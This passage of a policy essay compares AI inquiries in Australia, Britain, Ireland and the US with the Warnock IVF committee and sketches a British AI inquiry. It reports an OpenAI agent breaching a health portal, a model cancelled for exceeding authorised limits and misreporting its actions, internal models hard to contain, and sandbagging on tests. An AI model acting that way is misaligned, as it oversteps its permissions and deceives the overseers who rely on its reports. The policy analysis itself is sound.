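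The committee took eight months to report, and the government replied 16 months after the final report, on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). By then the government had published its own National AI Plan in December 2025, and it has since ruled out a single set of AI rules for the whole economy.

### The Joint Select Committee of 2026

Less than two years after its senators had dissented, the opposition Coalition proposed the next federal inquiry, a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence with members from both Houses. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the Liberal Party of Australia welcomed the government's support. Both Houses approved the committee on 20 August 2026. Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, became chair, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam became her deputy.

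The committee had to cover 13 areas, from national security and copyright to living standards, and report by 30 November (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). Submissions closed on 14 September. A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that this left only 16 working days to write submissions, and that Labor and the Coalition dominated the committee and had very likely already settled its findings. The last claim was a guess, but the complaint about time was justified, because a small organisation can hardly write careful evidence on national security and copyright in three weeks.

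In June an OpenAI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on its own) breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, but the public did not hear of it until September, after Parliament had set up the committee. Early in October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology to the committee. He said that new monitoring would let staff stop training if a model misused the internet, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

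Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared at a hearing on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions in advance, according to Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*. Duniam's complaint was fair, but it also supports putting someone on the panel who can write such questions. The Cambridge board had months to learn enough to question scientists, while these legislators had a few weeks alongside their other work.

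The members did not wait for their final report before giving advice. On 12 October they sent the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, an open letter of more than six pages, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises. They proposed that:

- the government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents;
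- companies that train models in Australia should have to give security agencies early access to them;
- the government should immediately review how it protects its own data;
- Parliament should have a continuing inquiry that could quickly review new regulation.

David Pocock, an independent senator, then said the prime minister's office had marked up a copy of the letter before the committee sent it to the prime minister. The notes included several suggestions from a senior adviser, who had written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Pocock feared that the committee was serving a political purpose. Briskey and Duniam insisted that it was working independently, and Briskey called the cooperation between parties a way of "getting above politics".

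The notes do not prove that the office changed any recommendation, and a committee can sensibly check that its advice is practical. But the letter was supposed to be independent advice to the prime minister. Letting an aide comment on it in private gave critics a reason to doubt all of it, including the parts the office never touched. A royal commission could have made the same mistake, though its members don't belong to the prime minister's party.

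The final report came in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee backed an AI safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment for creators whose work trains models, and penalties for companies that do not comply. The committee also wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* adds that the committee supported training advanced models in Australia, subject to conditions, and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

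Albanese announced mandatory safety and security protections on 10 November, about two weeks before the report came out. The October letter may have influenced that announcement, or ministers may have been planning it anyway. The government had signalled legislation for early 2027 before the committee held a hearing. The committee's timing was good because the government had a bill to write and could use the advice. The committee probably has its best chance of influencing the details of that bill.

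### Britain and Ireland

A House of Lords select committee under Lord Clement-Jones held an early inquiry. It reported in April 2018 that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and suggested a voluntary code instead. Eight years later another parliamentary committee wanted legislation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from each House of Parliament and permanent powers to question witnesses and require documents. It began its AI inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protected people well enough. According to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, a law professor, and witnesses included Google's global head of human rights and a research director from LawZero, an AI safety organisation.

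In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee described harm that was already occurring. People had used AI to make sexualised fake images of women and girls, for example, and officials had used it to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected minorities. The committee found that developers could too easily pass legal liability to the businesses that used their systems, and that no single body coordinated the regulators. It asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its 20 recommendations included duties on developers to check for risks and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

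The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said in the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". The members had hoped for a quick hearing from ministers. The new prime minister, who took office in the summer, had promoted Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who answered the committee's questions in February, and given him a seat at cabinet meetings. But the government missed the two-month deadline for a reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reported that it had made no commitments by then and that campaigners had written to the prime minister to complain.

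Four days after that deadline, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which deals much more directly with advanced AI. It identifies ten gaps in British rules for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests these models, but it relies on companies' cooperation and is not a regulator. It cannot insist on access to a model before release, require a company to report an incident, or stop a release when its assessment differs from the developer's. The committee recommended legislation to fill these gaps and wanted better protection for whistleblowers.

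The eleven MPs, led by Liam Byrne, admitted that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction, so they asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety. Britain could pursue the convention when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The MPs' report is the first in a series.

Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI also publishes in instalments. It held hearings from June to November 2025 and published 85 recommendations that December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. Its chair, Malcolm Byrne, promised further interim reports before a final one, RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI* reported. Publishing in parts suits a fast-moving subject, and the human rights committee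 conceded that no single report could keep up. But ministers can also use it to put off responding, by saying they are waiting for the next part.

In the January 2026 exchanges in which Baroness Harding of Winscombe and Lord Hunt praised Mary Warnock's work, peers asked ministers for a similar commission on AI rather than a parliamentary committee. Ministers had preferred to rely on the existing regulator in each field, and the government had still not appointed a commission when the business committee reported in November.

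### Commissions in the United States

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a defense act of August 2018. Committee leaders in Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The act gave the commission no subpoena power.

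The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had to consider how AI could serve national security, so it mostly asked how the country could stay ahead of China. Its final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and urged the government to raise spending on non-military AI research to 32 billion dollars a year by 2026. Congress put a number of the commission's proposals into later defence acts, partly because the commission had drafted recommendations as legislative text that congressional staff could copy into a bill.

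The commission worked largely in private at first, whereas Berger had opened his inquiry to the public from the start. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for its records, and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

Later proposals have had less success. In 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced a bill for a 20-member commission, split equally between the parties, to recommend how to regulate AI. Congress did not pass it. In 2024 the House set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published 89 recommendations that December and disbanded. In July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced a joint bill. Zoë Baird, who ran the Markle Foundation for more than twenty years, has argued for a commission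 created by Congress, which could give it subpoena power.

### The main inquiries compared

| Inquiry | Who appointed it | Members | Power to compel | Time taken | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | Congress, with two cabinet secretaries | 15, many from technology companies | None | About two and a half years | AI and national security | Congress adopted some proposals |
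| Australian Senate committee | The Senate | Senators, with a Labor chair | Formal right to summon | Eight months | Uptake of AI, its risks and benefits | Answered after 16 months; economy-wide rules ruled out |
| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Both Houses | 12 MPs and peers | Formal right to summon | 14 months | Whether the law protects rights | No reply by the deadline |
| Australian Joint Select Committee | Both Houses | MPs and senators, with a Labor chair | Formal right to summon | Three months | 13 areas | Over 40 recommendations; bill expected in 2027 |
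| UK business committee | The House of Commons | 11 MPs | Formal right to summon | Continuing | AI safety and security | First report, with ten gaps to fill |
| South Australian royal commission | The Governor, on the government's advice | Three commissioners | Witnesses and documents | Nine months planned | Economy, work, schools and public services; no data centres | Due by July 2027 |

South Australia's budget has no direct equivalent among the parliamentary inquiries, because those committees mainly use their parliament's own staff.

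### Panels that only assess evidence

The United Nations has taken a narrower approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and publish a summary each year, but they do not draft rules. Independent experts also write the *International AI Safety Report*, which aims to inform policymakers but makes no specific recommendations, according to the Australian Government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*.

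Separating scientific assessment from rule-making helps when governments disagree about regulation, since experts from rival countries may still agree on what a study found. The meetings at Falmouth and Ascot did something similar for recombinant DNA and left the rules to the NIH. The UN panel has no equivalent of the NIH, so each government will have to decide for itself how to act on the panel's findings.

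## Whether a comparable inquiry could work for advanced AI

Some writers, including Verity Harding, already treat British IVF policy as a model for AI. In her book, Harding rejects the usual comparison with the atomic bomb. The reviewer in Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review* was less hopeful, because companies rather than states are driving AI and national regulators seem unable to catch up. That doubt is most serious for advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones their developers are building.

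### Speed

Eight years passed between Warnock's appointment in 1982 and the act of 1990, while AI can change greatly in eight months. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test made up of puzzle games whose players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. Scores depend on how few moves a player needs compared with people. At the time, people could solve every game, and the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

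By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

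Evidence that a committee on AI heard in March would have been out of date long before the committee reported. However, the Warnock Committee needed only two of the eight years between its appointment and legislation, and politics took up the other six. Its main limit on embryo research did not depend on what laboratories could do in 1984, so it did not become outdated when their methods improved. A sensible rule for AI need not mention puzzle scores, which measure ability rather than danger.

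That reply works for the inquiry but not for the law that follows. In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to modernise parts of the 1990 act, and ministers had still not formally responded when PoliticsHome published its article on the subject. AI regulators could not wait that long for each correction. An AI inquiry would need to propose some measures that take effect before any act, and the act would have to let a regulator change the details.

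### Evidence that companies hold

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that its own tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and accurately reported its actions (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on both (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

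OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what counted as failure. The public learned of the result from the press and from the company. Members of an inquiry would want to see the tests and to know how badly the predecessor had done, since OpenAI had released it.

Employees could tell an inquiry a lot, but they have reason to be careful. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. They dispute this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, other employees now know that talking to an outside evaluator can lead to a dispute over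 their jobs.

The most important evidence may concern models that only their developers can use. Axios reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A panel that examined only products on sale would miss these models, a problem the Warnock Committee did not face.

Legal powers would help an AI inquiry more than they would have helped Warnock. A formal notice can protect a willing witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and can obtain test results that a company would not volunteer. Even without such notices, the Commons business committee held a useful session on 13 October. It heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that led them to leave, then put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic,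 Meta and Google DeepMind, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

An inquiry's power to summon witnesses cannot produce knowledge that the companies lack. If OpenAI's staff cannot explain why a newer model reports its own actions less accurately than an older one, the panel could not get an explanation by summoning them, though it could establish that they do not have one.

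### One country's rules

An inquiry in one country can lead to rules on how people there use AI, but developers elsewhere can ignore them. Britain is in a weak position to influence those developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that it lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the European Union's market power and China's economic weight.

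The best answer to this objection is the 14-day rule, which the New York team obeyed in 2016 although no law required it to. But the rule spread under unusually easy conditions. For more than thirty years nobody was technically able to break it, so adopting it put no country at a disadvantage. Scientists who broke it would also have had to publish their work to gain anything. An AI developer could profit from a forbidden model without publishing anything, and a government might want the model for its army.

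In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt argues that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems, and notes that 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is a better reason for hope than the spread of the 14-day rule, because it allows for rivalry between countries. It still depends on the American and Chinese governments sharing his view of the danger.

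Britain has some influence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British rule would cover at least one leading developer, unless the company moved the work. Firms gave a similar warning about South Australia's royal commission, saying that overreach might drive investment offshore, according to Mitchell (2026), in *South Australia launches AI royal commission amid caution*. Britain can also bring governments together. The declaration from its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was, as Ritchie and colleagues note, the first major one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. A British inquiry would probably have more effect abroad through a well-argued report than through the law that followed it.

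### A moral line and a disputed danger

The Warnock Committee could decide how much protection an embryo deserved without forecasting much. A panel on advanced AI would also have to judge how dangerous the systems are, and experts disagree about that. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, described two ways people might lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising properly, perhaps because the decisions come too fast or because competitors have automated more. In active loss of control, the system undermines supervision, because somebody designed it to or because training gave it goals nobody intended.

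According to the briefing, experts at that time agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a serious risk. A panel could now study real cases that have happened since, including the June breach of an Australian health portal by an OpenAI agent, but these have not settled how bad the worst case could be.

Recombinant DNA also raised a disputed technical risk, and scientists settled much of the dispute by feeding bacteria to mice. AI is harder to test in this way because a model, unlike K-12 bacteria, may behave differently when it is being studied, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence. The House of Lords Library used the term "sandbagging" for the possibility that a system hides what it can do by underperforming on tests, and Mowshowitz counts sandbagging among the things that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry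 about.

Part of the dispute is moral. Hunt wants developers to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is a scientific consensus that they can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Others would let them continue until somebody shows that the danger is real. No experiment can decide who should bear the burden of proof, or how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. A committee of lay people and specialists can reason about those questions now, much as the Warnock committee did about the embryo, and leave scientists to estimate how likely the harms are.

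### Candidate limits

An inspector could check the 14-day rule from laboratory records, and at first researchers gave up nothing by following it. Three kinds of limit on AI are often discussed, and none has both of these advantages to the same degree.

A regulator could limit computing power by capping the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This is the closest equivalent to counting days. Data centres keep logs, and an inspector can check the plan before training starts. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties, not a ban.

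Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, however. In July OpenAI tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without further training. It changed two settings so that the model could keep its reasoning and condense long histories (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Small teams can do well too. The winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source program that runs offline (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

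A cap on computing power would also soon start to constrain developers. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. A cap set at ten times the size of today's largest run would start to bind after about 20 months, and one set at a hundred times that size after a little over three years. To give developers the 32 years of freedom that embryologists had between 1984 and 2016, the cap would have to be 4³² times the size of today's largest run, or about 18 billion billion times, which is too high to limit any run that anyone could plan.

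A limit could instead depend on a model's measured capabilities, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. This is closer to the actual danger, and developers already test for such capabilities. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 includes separate assessments of biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

A score depends on who runs the test and how. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort with the standard setup and 99.9% at high effort with the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize also revised five of its metrics after the launch. A company close to a legal limit would have good reason to prefer the setup that produced the lower number. A capability threshold in criminal law would therefore invite the kind of argument that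 Warnock avoided by setting its limit in days. A licensing body could use a capability threshold more safely, since it can insist on the strongest setup its own testers can find, but it would still learn whether a model crossed the threshold only after the developer had built it.

A law could ban autonomous self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor without human approval. People who know nothing about computing can understand this rule, and they may value human control over later systems for its own sake. Formal compliance is easy to check, because an inspector can ask for the name of the person who approved each training run and the documents that person saw.

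Checking whether the approver exercised any judgment is much harder. The House of Lords Library described "automation bias", in which people trust automated decisions too much, and a manager who signs whatever a model proposes would technically comply with the rule. Developers can probably accept the rule easily today, since they can still name someone who approves each run, but accepting it will become harder. Mowshowitz thinks the industry is already approaching the automation of AI research, and a company that removes the human step may then move faster than one that keeps it.

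| Limit | Can an inspector check it? | Is it cheap to accept now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, from records, before training | Yes, if the cap is well above current use, but only for a few years | Ability can rise without more computing power |
| Measured capabilities | Only by running tests on a finished model | Depends on the threshold | Results vary greatly with the setup |
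| Self-improvement without human approval | The signature, yes; the judgement behind it, hardly | Probably, but for a shrinking period | Approval can become a formality |

An inquiry could use each of the three for a different purpose. Computing power would determine who has to register, as it does in Europe. Capability tests would determine how strict a developer's precautions must be, as with the containment levels for recombinant DNA. Human approval is the best candidate for a fixed rule in an act, because its justification does not depend on the current models.

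### Harm that has already happened

AI has already done some harm, so an inquiry could now set rules in advance only for the most serious possible harms, such as a permanent loss of control or a weapon that kills on a large scale.

Past AI incidents make an inquiry easier to set up in law, since a British minister who wanted to use the Inquiries Act could easily find events that had caused public concern. They also give a panel actual events to investigate, which the Asilomar conference lacked.

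The disadvantage is that present harm tends to draw attention away from other risks. In 2018 the Lords committee under Clement-Jones considered superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing", as Ritchie and colleagues recount. That judgement was reasonable given the evidence its members had, and it helped to justify relying on existing regulators for years afterwards. The committee also suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019, which took place at Bletchley Park in 2023. An inquiry with a wide remit would very likely focus on present harm too, because only people who have already been harmed can testify as victims. Limiting its terms of reference to the gravest risks would prevent this, provided that somebody else was dealing with the others.

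### Which developers want rules

British embryologists wanted a licensing law because they feared a ban. AI developers face no comparable threat in Britain. The House of Lords Library reports that over 100 parliamentarians support ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, but the Commons has never voted on a ban.

Some leaders of AI companies ask for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt quotes both men and concludes that the companies will not manage restraint on their own. Independent Australia's *AI giants sound alarm while racing towards superintelligence* makes the same complaint more sharply.

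Some developers are sincere when they offer to stop if everyone else does, but the offer doesn't commit any of them to act alone. An inquiry would learn more by asking which rules a developer would accept even if its rivals did not. OpenAI offered to support mandatory incident reporting in Australia, but this would add little to its burden because its conduct is already under scrutiny. In general, the companies agree on much less than that. After the October hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed for safety.

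This kind of disagreement can help a panel, because each company has a motive to expose the weakness of the rule its rival prefers. The panel would also need witnesses who gain nothing either way. Large developers can afford compliance departments that would bankrupt a small firm, so a rule that all the large developers welcome may keep newcomers out.

### A regulator or a pause instead

Many people think the time for inquiries has passed. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2026) wants Congress to create a new agency now, ideally with five members. It could investigate, demand regular disclosures from AI companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency rules against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license models. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for Britain that would oversee the most advanced AI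 development according to broad principles.

Unlike an inquiry, a regulator can give orders and keep learning after its first report, but it is hard to set one up. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bind "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to the House of Lords Library, ministers first planned a short bill, then reportedly a comprehensive one, and in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas rather than one big bill. In November 2026, more than two years after the election, a Commons committee was still asking for legislation. The Warnock Committee took less time than that to write its report. Going straight to a statute is faster only if ministers already know what they want to put in it.

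Sunstein's own plan contains a small inquiry, since the agency he proposes might have to report on risks within 90 days, in classified and public versions. A government that is ready to legislate should put the investigation inside the regulator, as he does.

A moratorium deals with speed more directly than either. Hunt wants Britain to lead the world towards one on superintelligence, and cites its record of regulating IVF early, though the British act came twelve years after the first IVF birth. Unlike the narrow, brief pause on recombinant DNA research, Hunt's moratorium would have no fixed end, and superintelligence is much harder to define than joining tumour-virus DNA to a plasmid. Developers could also argue for years about whether scientists had reached a consensus on safety.

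These objections apply only to an open-ended pause. A government could stop one named activity, such as training a successor model without human approval, for a fixed period while an inquiry worked out the conditions for resuming.

### A twelve-month inquiry, worked through

The following design is the author's own, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a British inquiry because British law already provides most of what such an inquiry would need.

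The panel would have nine members, with a chair from outside the industry and no more than four specialists, all of whom would publish their financial interests. It would answer three questions: which AI development should need permission, who should give it, and what developers must disclose. It would leave jobs, schools and copyright to other bodies. The balance of members and the narrow remit come from the Warnock Committee. The risk is that the public cares most about the issues the minister has excluded, as residents near South Australia's planned data centres do.

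The minister would set up the inquiry under the Inquiries Act, giving the chair the power, used in inquiries into disasters, to demand documents and testimony. The chair could arguably demand a model too, since the act allows a chair to require objects for testing. These powers would work on staff and files in Britain but would often fail on a parent company's files in California. The panel would have to negotiate for those files, and a company that refused would at least have to do so in public.

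Companies could show the panel unreleased models and test results in closed sessions, like those in which intelligence officers gave evidence to the Litvinenko inquiry. The chair, not the company, would decide what stayed secret, and would publish a list of the documents seen with a short description of each. That list would avoid the kind of secrecy that damaged Canada's commission on reproductive technologies. Companies might still claim that everything is sensitive, and a panel short of time might give in.

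The panel would publish an interim report at three months, an idea borrowed from Sunstein's 90 days and the provisional statement that Asilomar's organisers wrote overnight. The report would name the activities that need temporary rules, list what the panel had been unable to find out, and describe the results that would change the panel's mind, which the NIH never did for recombinant DNA. Public hearings would follow, so that witnesses could challenge a specific draft. Three months is very short, so the draft would lean heavily on whoever briefed the panel first. Ministers might also quote its reassurances and drop its warnings, as they did with the 1989 report on BSE. The panel could make this harder by putting each warning in the same sentence as the reassurance it qualifies.

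An inquiry cannot make rules, so ministers would adopt temporary ones based on its interim report. Developers would register large training runs, name the person who approved each one, report serious incidents promptly and let the AI Security Institute test unreleased models. The government would write these conditions into its contracts with AI companies, much as the NIH did with its grants, and ask other developers to sign up voluntarily.

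The precedents are the 1974 pause and the voluntary licensing authority of 1985. An article in BioNews groups the new British code of practice for embryo models with them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* sets out three stages, in which regulators first embed the voluntary code, then tighten control and finally settle a permanent scheme.

Temporary rules are the weakest part of the design. American biologists depended on the NIH for money, while the largest AI companies could probably do without British government contracts. Ministers might also delay permanent rules, as they did for six years with embryo research. Every temporary rule should therefore expire after 18 months unless Parliament renews it.

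The final report, at twelve months, would include a draft bill with alternative clauses on the most disputed point, probably whether to forbid self-improvement without human approval or only to license it. MPs could choose between the clauses in a free vote, as they did in 1990. The act would set the fixed line, and the numbers for computing power and capability tests would go in regulations, which ministers can change with Parliament's consent. The government would still have to find parliamentary time for the bill. The terms of reference would include its promise of a date, but a later minister could break that promise, at the risk of embarrassment.

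The simplest successor to the inquiry would be the AI Security Institute, with the power to license, inspect and refuse. Ministers told Parliament in January 2025 that they intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. It would take over the panel's evidence and some of its staff on the day the inquiry closed. Its board would follow the HFEA's model, with a lay chair and specialists in a minority. The most likely failure is that developers would hire its best people. Parliament should also have to review the act every two years, rather than every seven, as with the French bioethics law. Without a duty to review the law, a regulator's request can go unanswered, as the HFEA's 2023 request did.

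To protect its independence, the panel would publish every contact with ministers' offices and show them no drafts. This would spare it accusations of vetting like those The Queenslander reported over the Australian committee's letter. A panel completely separate from government might recommend something that civil servants know to be unworkable, but officials could warn it of such problems as witnesses, on the record.

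The plan depends on developers showing the panel their unreleased models, and the chair would know by the third month whether they had. If they had refused, the panel should name them in the interim report and advise ministers to bring in a bill at once, without waiting for the remaining nine months.
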